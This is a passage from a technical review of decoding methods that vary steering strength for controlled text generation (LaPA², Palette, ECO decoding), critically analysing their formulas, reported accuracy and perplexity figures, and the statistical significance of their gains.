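LaPA² adds α × log(total length ÷ prefix length) to the prefix's attention scores before the model converts them into shares. (This α is unrelated to ECO decoding's weights.) This multiplies the prefix's weight by (total length ÷ prefix length)^α. With α = ½ and equal attention otherwise, the prefix's share would be 36% at 100 tokens and 17% at 500, a slower decline than without the added term. With α = 1, it would level off at one half.

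The rule leaves λ alone and strengthens the signal inside the models that produce the attribute scores. These are the results with Air-Decoding on GPT-2 Medium:

| | 64 tokens: without → with LaPA² | 512 tokens: without → with LaPA² |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy | 96.1% → 97.7% | 89.1% → 94.3% |
| Sentiment perplexity | 27.0 → 36.6 | 21.7 → 33.7 |
| Topic accuracy | 96.2% → 96.5% | 81.2% → 84.1% |
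| Topic perplexity | 28.8 → 36.8 | 22.7 → 32.5 |

Perplexity rises by 55% for sentiment at 512 tokens, although Yang and colleagues describe the increase as moderate. With Air-Decoding, nearly all of the increase comes from an optional second component, which strengthens the plain language model's attention to the user's opening. At 256 tokens, the prefix-length rule alone raised sentiment accuracy only slightly, from 94.0% to 95.4%, and barely changed perplexity, from 22.3 to 21.9. Adding the second component raised accuracy to 98.1% and perplexity to 33.9.

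The length rule raises perplexity with some methods. When the prefix steered GPT-2 directly, without a classifier, the rule raised accuracy from 68.1% to 76.9% but also raised perplexity from 25.1 to 36.8. On models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, LaPA² reduced toxicity with all three prompt-based methods tested but raised perplexity with two of them.

In one experiment, they replaced the growing boost with a constant one, set to the value for a 128-token sequence, and generated 256 tokens. For Air-Decoding, the growing boost was better on both accuracy (98.1% against 95.4%) and perplexity (33.9 against 36.9). The growing boost was also better on both measures for PREADD, a method that compares the model's output with and without a prompt. For the directly steered GPT-2, the constant boost gave higher accuracy but also higher perplexity. This favours a changing strength over a fixed one, although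 they tried only one constant value.

LaPA² strengthens control late in the text, while PPLM's texts became less repetitive when steering stopped after 20 tokens. Both approaches can make sense, because a topic may need only a few mentions but a positive tone has to last. LaPA² is of little use for chat replies of a sentence or two, since its gains were already small at 64 tokens.

A system can also learn how strength should change over time. Zhou and Van de Cruys train their controller for diffusion models with a reward given only when the text is complete, because half-masked text gives little information about the final quality. They look for a schedule that suits a whole task rather than individual texts, because the feedback from any one text is noisy. This approach requires many training runs and an automatic way to score finished texts.

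### Palette: combining attributes that overlap

Attributes can interfere with each other, which is another reason to vary the steering strength besides position. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a formal style with a child's tone. A child's tone is usually informal, so adding the two influences weakens the formality.

Their method uses no classifier. For each attribute, it runs the language model with a prompt such as "The following conversation is one that is happy and positive." A simple linear combination then adds up the log-probabilities from these runs, each with a fixed weight. Palette makes the weight depend on the token's probability p under that attribute's prompt:

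weight = strength of the attribute × (1 + 1/p)

Palette starts its derivation by splitting each token's probability into cases, according to whether each attribute's model would choose that token. It then requires the conditional mutual information between attributes, which measures how much one attribute's choice reveals about another's once the final token is known, to be as small as possible. Palette treats this quantity as the amount of overlap between attributes. The formula follows after several approximations.

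The formula is unusable as it stands, because a token with a probability of 0.001 would get a weight of 1,001. Yang and colleagues therefore replace 1/p with 1/sigmoid(p). Since p is between 0 and 1, the factor in brackets is then almost constant, varying only between about 2.37 and 3. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the weighted difference between their log-probabilities is 11.96 with Palette's factor and 11.74 with a constant factor of 3. Any advantage over linear combination may come mostly from giving the attributes more weight overall.

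Palette's results varied by model. In a test with 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan board, it had the lowest toxicity on Llama2-7b (0.159, against 0.199 for linear combination and 0.270 without steering). On Pythia-12b and MPT-7b, linear combination and PREADD both produced slightly less toxic text than Palette. In reversing the sentiment of a film review, Palette did best on Llama2-7b and MPT-7b but not on Pythia-12b.

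The most relevant test set two prompts in conflict. One asked for non-toxic text with a slightly negative sentiment, and the other asked for a very positive sentiment. Averaged over ten ratios between the two strengths, the positive sentiment score was 0.556 with Palette and 0.533 with linear combination. With the sentiments swapped, the scores were 0.569 and 0.556. Perplexity was much lower with Palette, about 6.6 against more than 15. Palette handled the conflict better, but the gain in control was small.

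The LaPA² experiments include an independent test of Palette on openings chosen to provoke toxic text. At 64 tokens on LLaMA-2 7B, Palette's toxicity was 42.9%, compared with 29.7% for PREADD. On Pythia-12b, its toxicity was much lower than PREADD's (22.0% against 36.2%), but its text was very repetitive and had a perplexity of 132.8. These results suggest that Palette is not a dependable choice for controlling one attribute. They provide little evidence about overlapping attributes, because the test used a single non-toxic prompt.

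### Which rule needs what

| Method | Keywords | Training data | Extra models or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-PAW, heuristic | A list for each attribute | None beyond the classifier's | None |
| CAT-PAW, trained | None while generating | Text with a relevance score for each word | One small layer on the language model |
| Air-Decoding | None | About 5,000 texts per class | One run of the language model per class, each with its own prefix |
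| LaPA² | None | None | None, but it needs an existing prefix-based method and access to the model's attention |
| Palette | None | None | One prompted run of the language model per attribute |

If a classifier is already in place and the attribute has a reliable word list, heuristic CAT-PAW takes the least effort to try. It needs a threshold for each attribute, so the sweep covers two settings instead of only λ. Air-Decoding is the better choice when the application needs high accuracy and labelled texts are available. For texts of several hundred words, LaPA² is worth adding to Air-Decoding, preferably without the component that strengthens attention to the opening. For an attribute with neither a word list nor data to train a regulator, Shin and colleagues' ECO decoding derives the strength from entropy.

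## Setting the strength from entropy: ECO decoding

ECO decoding, short for entropy-based control, resets the control strength at every token using two entropies. One measures how spread out the language model's probabilities are, and the other does the same for the classifier's scores. ECO gives the language model more weight when one token has nearly all the probability, and gives the classifier more weight when its scores clearly separate the candidates.

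ECO works with FUDGE, Director or DASC and needs no keyword list or extra training. However, Shin and colleagues describe parts of the method inconsistently, and the possible readings differ greatly in how much the strength can change.

### The algorithm

At each token, the system goes through six steps:

1. Take the k tokens that the language model considers most probable.
2. Divide their probabilities by a temperature τ, apply a softmax and compute the entropy of the result. This is the model entropy.
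3. Do the same with the classifier's scores for these k tokens, which need the softmax because they do not sum to 1. This is the classifier entropy.
4. Turn each entropy into a weight, α = 1 + 1 ÷ (1 + entropy). Call the two weights α_lm and α_c.
5. Combine the model and the classifier using these weights:

   P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far)^α_lm × P(attribute | text so far plus that token)^(λ × α_c)

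6. Choose the token with the highest result.

An entropy of zero gives α = 2, and α falls toward 1 as the entropy rises. If both weights equalled 1, ECO would be ordinary weighted decoding. The developer still has to choose λ by a sweep, because ECO only varies the strength around it.

When Shin and colleagues timed emotion control on the 176-million-parameter DialoGPT, ECO increased the time per token by at most 1.5%. The time rose from 3.087 to 3.114 milliseconds with FUDGE, from 1.143 to 1.160 with Director and from 1.116 to 1.123 with DASC.

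One of the paper's examples shows the intended effect. An adviser tells a student which courses to take, and the student's reply should be a commissive (a commitment). With a fixed strength, Director produced a muddled remark about having to take "two thirds of course". With ECO, it produced "Thanks, I'll take that course."

### Why entropy might mark the right places

The idea behind the model entropy is that grammar often dictates the next word, and that the model is confident when it does. To check this, Shin and colleagues averaged DialoGPT's entropy by part of speech:

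| Part of speech | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Prepositions | 3.04 |
| Punctuation | 3.69 |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 4.27 |
| Adverbs | 4.41 |
| Verbs | 4.58 |
| Nouns | 4.81 |
| Adjectives | 5.00 |
| Auxiliaries, such as "will" | 5.10 |
| Interjections | 5.47 |

Content words mostly have higher entropy than function words, and the 1.1-billion-parameter DialoGPT shows a similar pattern. Auxiliaries are function words, but they have higher entropy than verbs in both models and higher entropy than adjectives in the small model.

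The strength would differ very little between these averages. An entropy of 3.04 gives α_lm = 1.25, and an entropy of 5.00 gives 1.17. If the classifier entropy stays the same, the classifier gets 7% more relative weight at a typical adjective than at a typical preposition. Individual positions vary more than the averages do, so the effect at a particular word can be larger.

High entropy also does not guarantee that an attribute word would fit. After "The painting", a model might divide its probability evenly among "of", "was", "by" and "shows". This gives the maximum entropy for four options, but "good" would still be ungrammatical. High entropy only indicates that several words are likely, whereas CAT-PAW's keyword rule checks whether attribute words are likely.

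### How far the strength can move

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest value of

α_lm × log P(token | text so far) + λ × α_c × log P(attribute | text so far plus that token)

Dividing the combined score by α_lm does not change which token scores highest. The classifier's log-score then has a weight of λ × α_c ÷ α_lm, which is the effective strength. Since α_c and α_lm both lie between 1 and 2, the effective strength lies between λ/2 and 2λ.

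The next table gives the effective strength as a multiple of λ. From here on, entropies are in nats, which use natural logarithms, so four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats, equivalent to 2 bits. The formula does not specify a unit, although α depends on it.

| | Classifier entropy 0.2 | Classifier entropy 1 | Classifier entropy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model entropy 0.2** | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
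| **Model entropy 1** | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| **Model entropy 2** | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The strength rises above λ exactly when the classifier entropy is lower than the model entropy. The range of strengths is narrower in practice because the entropy of k options cannot exceed ln k. With ten candidates, α is at least 1.303, so the effective strength stays between 0.65λ and 1.53λ.

ECO never reduces the strength by more than half, so unlike CAT-PAW, it cannot come close to switching steering off. In the earlier example, the output becomes "The painting good" once the strength exceeds about 4.95, so any λ above 9.9 produces this error whatever the entropies are.

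With sampling, α_lm would also make the text less random, even at λ = 0. Raising all the probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, which is the same as lowering the sampling temperature. Shin and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their experiments, so they did not measure how much this matters.

### The two-step example again

In the painting example, no fixed λ is both low enough for "of" to outscore "good" at step 1 and high enough for "lovely" to outscore "old" at step 2. ECO can get both words at λ = 6 if the entropies are favourable. The entropies in this table are invented.

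| | Model entropy | Classifier entropy | Effective strength | Required | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 | below 4.95 | of |
| Step 2, decisive classifier | 2.0 | 0.3 | 8.0 | above 7.60 | lovely |
| Step 2, undecided classifier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | above 7.60 | old |

The third row is more realistic than the second. At step 2, the classifier gives "old" 0.50 and "lovely" 0.60, which are nearly equal, so its entropy should be high. ECO then leaves the strength at 6, and the reply lacks the attribute.

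Computing the entropies from the example's own numbers gives a worse result. If the two words at each step are the only candidates, and each pair of probabilities or scores is rescaled to sum to 1, the effective strength is 5.03 at step 1 and 5.73 at step 2. Both choices are then wrong, and no other λ would make both right.

This happens because the unbalanced scores at step 1 make the classifier look more decisive there than at step 2, so ECO gives it more weight. Entropy measures how sharply a classifier separates the candidates, but not whether it scores the right one highest. ECO helps most when the classifier's decisive scores are also correct, which is another reason to fix unbalanced scores before making the strength dynamic.

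### Several attributes

For several attributes, ECO computes a separate classifier weight for each one. For a happy question, the rule is

P(token | text so far, happy, question) ∝ P(token | text so far)^α_lm × P(happy | text so far plus that token)^(λ × α_happy) × P(question | text so far plus that token)^(λ × α_question)

ECO still has only one λ to tune, however many attributes the user requests. This avoids searching through combinations of strengths, but the weights of two attributes can never differ by more than a factor of two. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the highest usable λ for FUDGE ranged from 3 to 20 depending on the attribute, which is a wider range than ECO can cover with a single λ.

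Shin and colleagues also present ECO as a remedy for classifiers whose scores differ in scale, but the formula gives more weight to the classifier that already has more influence. In the earlier case, happiness scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and question scores only from 0.45 to 0.55. With two candidates at these extremes and the same simple rescaling as before, α is 1.75 for happiness and 1.59 for the question, so ECO slightly widens the imbalance. Any improvement with several attributes probably comes from varying the strength between tokens, not from a better balance between classifiers. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs to be normalized for the number of classes in each attribute.

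### Three inconsistencies in the description

In one sentence, Shin and colleagues introduce the formula as a way to give more weight to distributions with higher entropy, but it gives them less weight. This is almost certainly a slip, since they write shortly before it that distributions with lower uncertainty count for more. The same sentence appears in the version in the conference proceedings.

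The second inconsistency matters more. The main formula is 1 + 1 ÷ (1 + entropy), but the appendix gives 1 + 1 ÷ entropy. The two are similar at high entropy but very different at low entropy:

| Entropy | 1 + 1 ÷ (1 + entropy) | 1 + 1 ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

The appendix version has no upper limit, so the strength could fall outside the range from λ/2 to 2λ. With the invented entropies from the two-step example, the effective strengths at λ = 6 would be 1.7 and 17.3 instead of 4.6 and 8.0.

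The experiments may have used the appendix version, 1 + 1 ÷ entropy. Shin and colleagues prefer their formula to an exponential alternative, 1 + exp(−entropy), because it offers a wider range of strengths at low entropy. The appendix version does offer a wider range, but the main formula's weights stay between 1 and 2, like the exponential's.

The third problem is the softmax, which Shin and colleagues describe applying to probabilities instead of the usual raw scores (logits). Those probabilities have already been through a softmax. They differ by at most 1, so at τ = 1 the second softmax can make one candidate at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as another, and even a very confident model looks undecided.

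In the earlier example "Thank you very", the next-token probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Their entropy is 0.17, which gives α_lm = 1.86. A second softmax raises the entropy to 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39, and lowers α_lm to 1.44. Four equally likely tokens would give α_lm = 1.42, so after a second softmax ECO would treat this nearly certain prediction almost the same as a uniform one.

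Under this reading, with ten candidates and τ = 1, α_lm stays between 1.303 and 1.310 and α_c between 1.303 and 1.314. The effective strength would always be within 1% of λ, so it would be nearly fixed. With more candidates, the ranges are even narrower.

*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) uses a related rule that avoids such a narrow range. The method steers image-description models to stop them from mentioning objects that are not in the image, and it limits the steering at each token according to the entropy. It first standardizes the entropy using statistics from a held-out calibration set. A sigmoid then maps the result onto a chosen range of strengths, so typical differences in entropy produce noticeable differences in strength.

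### The temperature test

Shin and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 10 while using Director to control emotion:

| Temperature τ | Emotion accuracy | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.74% | 90.30 |
| 0.5 | 82.82% | 90.30 |
| 1 | 82.82% | 90.30 |
| 5 | 83.28% | 90.28 |
| 10 | 85.69% | 89.57 |

They conclude that ECO is not very sensitive to temperature within a reasonable range. However, the table's results don't match a literal reading of the softmax. Under that reading, α_lm could range from 1.303 to almost 2 at τ = 0.1 but should be nearly fixed at τ = 1. Yet raising τ from 0.1 to 1 changed the number of correct replies by only one out of 1,286. Raising it from 1 to 10 should have had almost no effect, but accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points and grammar fell by 0.7.

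The program therefore probably does not follow the printed steps. The obvious alternative is that it feeds logits into the softmax, but this does not clearly explain the table either, because raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 should also change the resulting entropies considerably. The two versions of the paper link to different code repositories, and neither text makes clear which input the program uses.

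A high enough temperature turns ECO back into a fixed strength for any inputs. It makes both distributions nearly flat, so both entropies approach ln k, the two weights become nearly equal and the effective strength approaches λ. A temperature close to zero normally has the same result, because each distribution collapses onto its top candidate and both weights approach 2.

If λ was the same in every row, the row for τ = 10 should thus be the closest to an ordinary fixed strength. Compared with that row, ECO at τ = 1 was less accurate but more grammatical, which suggests that it mostly weakened the classifier's influence. This would happen if the classifier's scores were usually flatter than the model's probabilities. The comparison does not show that ECO is worse than a fixed strength, because lowering a fixed λ would also reduce accuracy and improve grammar.

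Anyone implementing ECO can check for these problems by recording α_c ÷ α_lm for each token of a few hundred replies. If the ratio stays within a few percent of a constant, the strength is effectively fixed and the entropy calculation adds little.

### Which entropy does the work

Shin and colleagues also compared four ways of setting the weights when using Director to control emotion and dialog act together. According to their caption, one uses the language model's distribution and the other three use the classifier's.

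| Rule | Emotion accuracy | Dialog-act accuracy | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 80.48% | 60.65% | 90.22 |
| Model entropy only | 79.24% | 58.63% | 90.31 |
| Exponential: 1 + exp(−entropy) | 80.48% | 61.12% | 90.21 |
| Linear: 1 + log V − entropy | 80.17% | 60.96% | 90.21 |
| Reciprocal: 1 + 1 ÷ entropy | 81.18% | 61.20% | 90.23 |

In the linear rule, V is presumably the number of options, so that the weight falls to 1 when the distribution is completely flat.

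Model entropy alone did worse than a fixed strength on both attributes, although its grammar score was slightly higher. If only α_lm varies, the effective strength is λ ÷ α_lm, which is always below λ, so the classifier has less influence at every token. This may explain the lower accuracy, and a somewhat higher λ might have recovered some of the loss. The other four rows are easier to compare because their grammar scores are nearly identical.

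The differences among those four are small. Out of 1,286 replies, the reciprocal rule produced nine more with the correct emotion than the fixed strength did, and seven more with the correct dialog act. Shin and colleagues conclude that the linear rule tends to hurt performance, but it produced four fewer correct emotions and four more correct dialog acts than the fixed strength. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, especially given the evaluators' error rates.

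The meaning of the reciprocal row is also unclear, because its accuracy and grammar scores match those reported for the complete method, which uses both entropies. Either the complete method in that experiment used only the classifier entropy, or the caption is wrong. The table does not show whether adding the model entropy to the classifier entropy helps.

### Uncertainty as a signal in other methods

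Other decoding methods also base the strength of their intervention on the model's uncertainty. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works with models that run the same layers several times before producing a token. The prediction after the first pass is cruder than the final one. The method multiplies each token's final probability by a power of the ratio of its final probability to its first-pass probability. This has the same form as weighted decoding, with the ratio in place of the classifier's score.

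They set the strength from the gap between the two most probable tokens:

strength = maximum strength × (1 − (highest probability − second-highest probability))

The strength is 4% of the maximum when the top two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, and it reaches the maximum when they are equal. Unlike ECO's main formula, the rule can therefore almost switch the guidance off. It also doesn't require computing an entropy.

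The variable strength had a small advantage over a fixed one. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, it gave the higher average in six of seven model configurations, by 0.01 to 0.47 percentage points. A 2.6-billion-parameter model solved 61.9% of the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems without guidance, 70.6% with a fixed strength and 73.3% with the variable one. On AIME 2025, the fixed strength did better, with 58.3% against 56.9%. The results for writing code were also mixed.

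Reducing the strength when the model is confident has only a small advantage, partly because a fixed strength already has less effect there. With a fixed strength, guidance added 6.4 to 13.3 points on the fifth of science questions where the model was least confident, and at most 0.4 points on the most confident fifth. Guidance at a fixed strength rarely changes a confident choice, because the gap between that choice and the alternatives is too large. The same is true in weighted decoding. Reducing the strength is most useful when the strength is high. Liu and colleagues found that their rule still improved accuracy at maximum strengths where a fixed strength overshot.

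Entropy provides only part of the information needed to make good decoding decisions. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small network that picks one of four sampling temperatures for each token. Training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and left the language model unchanged. A version given only the entropy scored 72.0%, about the same as the fixed settings (71% to 72%). A version given the language model's internal state reached about 78%, and one also given the number of tokens remaining exceeded 80%.

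The better policy usually left more randomness at high-entropy tokens, which is somewhat consistent with ECO's intuition. But Su and colleagues found no simple rule that explained the policy's choices.

Neither of these studies concerns attributes. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence, although it uses activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The researchers steered two models toward fear, toward sadness or away from toxicity, but only at a set share of tokens. They compared rules that differed only in which tokens were steered.

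Two of the rules chose tokens by entropy, one where it was high and the other where it had just risen. The best rules instead chose tokens by how far the model's internal state was from the target behaviour. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, these rules shifted the output two to three times as much as the entropy rules or a random choice did. Eshraghi and colleagues attribute this to entropy being only weakly related to the target behaviour.

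Steering may still do less damage at high-entropy tokens. One test used ordinary instructions and steered half of the tokens away from toxicity. Perplexity was 28.1 when the system chose high-entropy tokens and 30.2 when it chose at random, although the difference is within the reported variation. The best selection rules gave about 24, close to the unsteered model's 23.0. The high-entropy result fits Shin and colleagues' finding that using model entropy alone gave slightly better grammar but less control. ECO also uses the classifier's entropy, which depends on the attribute, so these results are weaker evidence against that half of the method.

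## Testing whether dynamic strength improves the trade-off

The main evidence that a dynamic strength works better than a well-chosen fixed one comes from Shin and colleagues' own experiments with ECO. ECO had higher attribute accuracy in all 22 main comparisons, by a median of 1.8 percentage points, but many of these gains are small enough to be due to chance. A few labels also dominate the test data, so even a high accuracy may reflect little control.

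### How the experiments worked

Most of the tests used *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), a set of 13,118 short conversations from websites for people learning English. Three experts labelled the emotion and dialog act of every utterance, with 78.9% agreement.

For each test item, the system receives the conversation so far and a requested attribute, which is the label of the original reply, and writes its own reply. The emotion test has 1,286 items after Shin and colleagues left out utterances labelled as having no emotion. They also used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about practical tasks such as booking hotels and trains.

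The language models were DialoGPT with 176 million or 1.1 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. All of them stayed frozen, so Director and DASC ran without the joint training they were designed for. Decoding was greedy, so each system produced one reply per context. Two separate classifiers scored the results, with error rates of about 10% for emotion and 19% for dialog act.

Shin and colleagues measured each model's grammar score without steering, then tuned λ for each method until the grammar score roughly matched it before comparing accuracy. This is fair because any method can gain accuracy by giving up fluency. λ also has to be tuned separately for each method because the same λ can produce a different average strength under ECO.

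The unsteered model's score is a somewhat arbitrary target, because that model is not always the most fluent. With the small DialoGPT, the grammar score usually rose and then fell as λ increased, so it could match the unsteered score at more than one value of λ. Shin and colleagues used only the falling part of the curve. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models. In all seven of its tasks, perplexity was lowest at a weak guidance setting of 0.5, and for sentiment it fell from 84 without guidance to 31. A model steered to match the unsteered score can therefore still be less fluent than one steered more weakly.

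Shin and colleagues do not say which data they tuned λ on. If they tuned it on the test replies, the reported accuracies for both methods may be slightly too high.

### Results for one attribute

Without steering, the small DialoGPT had a grammar score of 90.21 on DailyDialog's emotion data and 91.24 on its dialog-act data.

| Attribute | Classifier | Accuracy: fixed | Accuracy: ECO | Gain (points) | Grammar: fixed → ECO |
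|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | FUDGE | 76.98% | 81.03% | 4.05 | 90.30 → 90.34 |
| Emotion | Director | 79.94% | 82.82% | 2.88 | 90.23 → 90.30 |
| Emotion | DASC | 74.65% | 75.74% | 1.09 | 90.30 → 90.39 |
| Dialog act | FUDGE | 41.07% | 46.42% | 5.35 | 90.98 → 91.00 |
| Dialog act | Director | 70.96% | 71.56% | 0.60 | 91.18 → 91.15 |
| Dialog act | DASC | 42.59% | 47.17% | 4.58 | 91.13 → 91.13 |

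The grammar scores do not match exactly, but the differences are too small to explain the larger gains. In ECO's temperature test, accuracy and grammar traded off at roughly 4 points to 1, so a grammar difference of 0.1 would account for about 0.4 points of accuracy. ECO's grammar score was equal or higher in five of the six rows, so correcting for the differences would usually make its advantage slightly larger.

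ECO did not make the replies more repetitive. Dist-1, the share of distinct words, stayed the same or rose by up to 0.03. Word overlap with the human replies hardly changed.

### Which gains are larger than chance

Shin and colleagues report no margins of error, so the error figures here are estimates from their published accuracies. For a system with accuracy p on n replies, the standard error is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). With p = 0.80 and n = 1,286, this is 1.1 percentage points. If two such systems had answered separate sets of contexts, a difference between them would need to exceed about 3.1 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

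The fixed strength and ECO answered the same contexts, which makes the comparison more precise. Replies that both methods get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. The uncertainty depends on how many replies only one method gets right. The standard error is roughly the square root of that number, divided by n. Shin and colleagues do not publish this number, so the next table uses assumed values of 10% and 20% of the replies. A gain of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance.

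| Emotion test | Extra correct replies with ECO | Gain in standard errors, if 10% differ | Gain in standard errors, if 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, DialoGPT 176M | 52 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Director, DialoGPT 176M | 37 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| DASC, DialoGPT 176M | 14 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Director, DialoGPT 1.1B | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Director, Llama 2 7B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The gains for FUDGE and Director on the small model are probably real, while the gain for DASC could easily be chance. On the two larger models, emotion accuracy rose only from 75.66% to 76.05% and from 75.43% to 75.66%. Neither gain could be statistically significant under any assumption. Even if ECO had changed the verdict on only three Llama 2 replies, all for the better, three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

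ECO's gain is 2.65 points smaller on the largest model than on the smallest, but this difference is only about 1.5 to 2 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that ECO stops helping as models grow.

The dialog-act results need a separate calculation because they come from a different number of replies. An accuracy of 70.96% is impossible with 1,286 replies, since 912 correct replies would give 70.92% and 913 would give 71.00%. Shin and colleagues do not state how many replies they used. If they used every test utterance that follows another one, there would be about 6,740, and the standard error of each accuracy would be about 0.6 points. The gains for FUDGE and DASC are well beyond chance with either number of replies, but Director's gain of 0.60 points may well be due to chance.

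All 22 comparisons favour ECO, which is further evidence that it helps. If ECO had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in four million tries. The comparisons are far from independent, because many share the same contexts and classifiers, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, and a small average benefit in these tests is more plausible.

### Why 75% accuracy may show little control

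Happiness dominates the emotion labels. These are the counts for the DailyDialog test set from Li, Braud and Amblard (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning for Depression Detection in Dialogs*, with the shares calculated from them:

| Emotion | Test utterances | Share of emotional utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1,019 | 71.8% |
| Anger | 118 | 8.3% |
| Surprise | 116 | 8.2% |
| Sadness | 102 | 7.2% |
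| Disgust | 47 | 3.3% |
| Fear | 17 | 1.2% |

*Emotional Conversation Generation with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2020) gives the same counts. In the whole collection, the share of happiness is 74%.

A system that ignored the request and always wrote a happy reply would therefore score about 72%. Shin and colleagues used 1,286 of these 1,419 utterances, probably leaving out those that open a conversation and so have nothing to reply to. Depending on which utterances they dropped, the always-happy score could be between 69% and 79%. The fixed-strength results for FUDGE (77.0%) and DASC (74.7%) fall inside this range, as do all the results for the two larger models.

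These systems do not necessarily write happy replies every time, but overall accuracy does not show how well they express each emotion, and Shin and colleagues do not report accuracy for each one. A system with 75% accuracy on every emotion would have an overall accuracy of 75%, but so would one with 100% on happiness and about 12% on each of the other five. If all six emotions counted equally, the first system would still score 75%, while the second would score 27%.

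The same problem affects the gains. FUDGE's 52 extra correct replies could all be happy ones, which would raise accuracy on happiness by about 6 points, or they could all express other emotions, which would raise accuracy on those by about 14 points. The second improvement would be much more useful, because models seldom need help sounding cheerful in a friendly conversation.

For dialog acts, 3,534 of the 7,740 test utterances (46%) are "inform", so a system that always gave information would score about 46%. With a fixed strength, FUDGE (41.1%) and DASC (42.6%) scored lower than that. ECO raised them to 46.4% and 47.2%, about the same as always giving information. So two of ECO's largest gains were in cases where the methods barely controlled the dialog act, and Director, the only one of the three that clearly did, gained least.

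Shin and colleagues do not report the uncontrolled model's accuracy, which makes these figures harder to interpret. As in the main DASC test, the requested attributes come from the original replies, so an unsteered model will often produce them anyway. If the uncontrolled DialoGPT scored 70% on emotion, ECO raised the benefit of steering with FUDGE from 7 points to 11. If it scored 40%, the benefit rose from 37 points to 41, a much smaller proportional increase. Zhang and colleagues did include an unsteered baseline in their test of DASC.

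### Two attributes at once

The next test again used the small DialoGPT and targeted an emotion and a dialog act together. The accuracies in this test do fit a total of 1,286 replies, so the number of extra correct replies can be calculated.

| Classifier | Emotion: fixed → ECO | Extra correct | Dialog act: fixed → ECO | Extra correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 66.17% → 66.41% | 3 | 44.17% → 45.57% | 18 |
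| Director | 80.48% → 81.18% | 9 | 60.65% → 61.20% | 7 |
| DASC | 75.19% → 77.22% | 26 | 51.17% → 54.12% | 38 |

Only DASC's gains are likely to be more than chance, and its gain for emotion is borderline. With DASC, word overlap with the human replies (ROUGE-1) also fell from 8.22 to 7.60, which indicates a change in content but not necessarily worse replies.

With a fixed strength, FUDGE and DASC were more accurate on dialog acts in this experiment than when they controlled dialog act alone. Shin and colleagues say this is probably not a real improvement, because the data differed and the methods had to match a lower grammar score.

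A user who asks for a happy question wants both attributes in the same reply, but the results give accuracy only for each attribute separately. With ECO, Director got the emotion right in 81% of replies and the dialog act right in 61%, so the share with both right could be anywhere from 42% to 61%.

### MultiWOZ

ECO's largest gain was on MultiWOZ, with Llama 2 and two attributes. All of these results use Director.

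| Model | Request | Emotion: fixed → ECO | Dialog act: fixed → ECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT 176M | One attribute | 73.99% → 75.31% | 67.30% → 67.92% |
| DialoGPT 176M | Both | 63.62% → 66.52% | 49.29% → 52.59% |
| Llama 2 7B | One attribute | 65.73% → 68.45% | 40.89% → 42.53% |
| Llama 2 7B | Both | 59.57% → 65.80% | 23.90% → 28.87% |

The gains of 6.2 and 5.0 points in the last row are evidence that ECO can help larger models too. They also fit Shin and colleagues' argument that a dynamic strength is especially useful with several attributes. However, dialog-act control was very poor in this test. With four dialog acts, the most common one must make up at least 25% of the labels, so always producing it would beat the fixed strength's 23.9%. Variety also fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55 on Dist-2.

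MultiWOZ has no labels for these attributes, so Shin and colleagues labelled it with the same classifiers they later used to evaluate the output. Those classifiers were trained on DailyDialog, and the emotion classifier apparently had no neutral option. It would then have to label a plain statement about a train's departure time as happy, angry or one of the other four emotions. If it always labelled such statements happy, a system could score well on happiness by producing more of them.

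The same classifier scored both methods, so the comparison still has some value. But the scores measure agreement with that classifier, including its mistakes, and are weaker evidence of whether a person would see the requested emotion. Shin and colleagues also do not report the number of MultiWOZ test replies, so the margin of error is unknown.

### Whole trade-off curves

Shin and colleagues also varied λ and plotted grammar against accuracy for Director and DASC. At the same grammar score, ECO was more accurate than both for emotion, for dialog act, and for the two together. The curves are stronger evidence than the tables because they don't depend on matching the methods at a single point. However, they have no error bars, and Director's results with two attributes fluctuated as λ changed. There are no curves for FUDGE, which had the largest gains on DailyDialog.

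It is important to compare methods along the whole trade-off curve because the better method can change from one part to another. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the curves for giving a model a persona often crossed or changed direction, which made comparisons at a single threshold unstable. The paper therefore compares the highest trait score each method reaches at or above a given level of coherence, and repeats this over a range of levels.

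Curves can also show whether a method makes λ easier to choose. Liu and colleagues found that a fixed strength for generating text worked well only between about 0.2 and 0.3, because early changes affected everything that followed. Their variable strength still helped with a maximum of 0.5 to 1. A method with a wide usable range can need less tuning even if its best result is no better.

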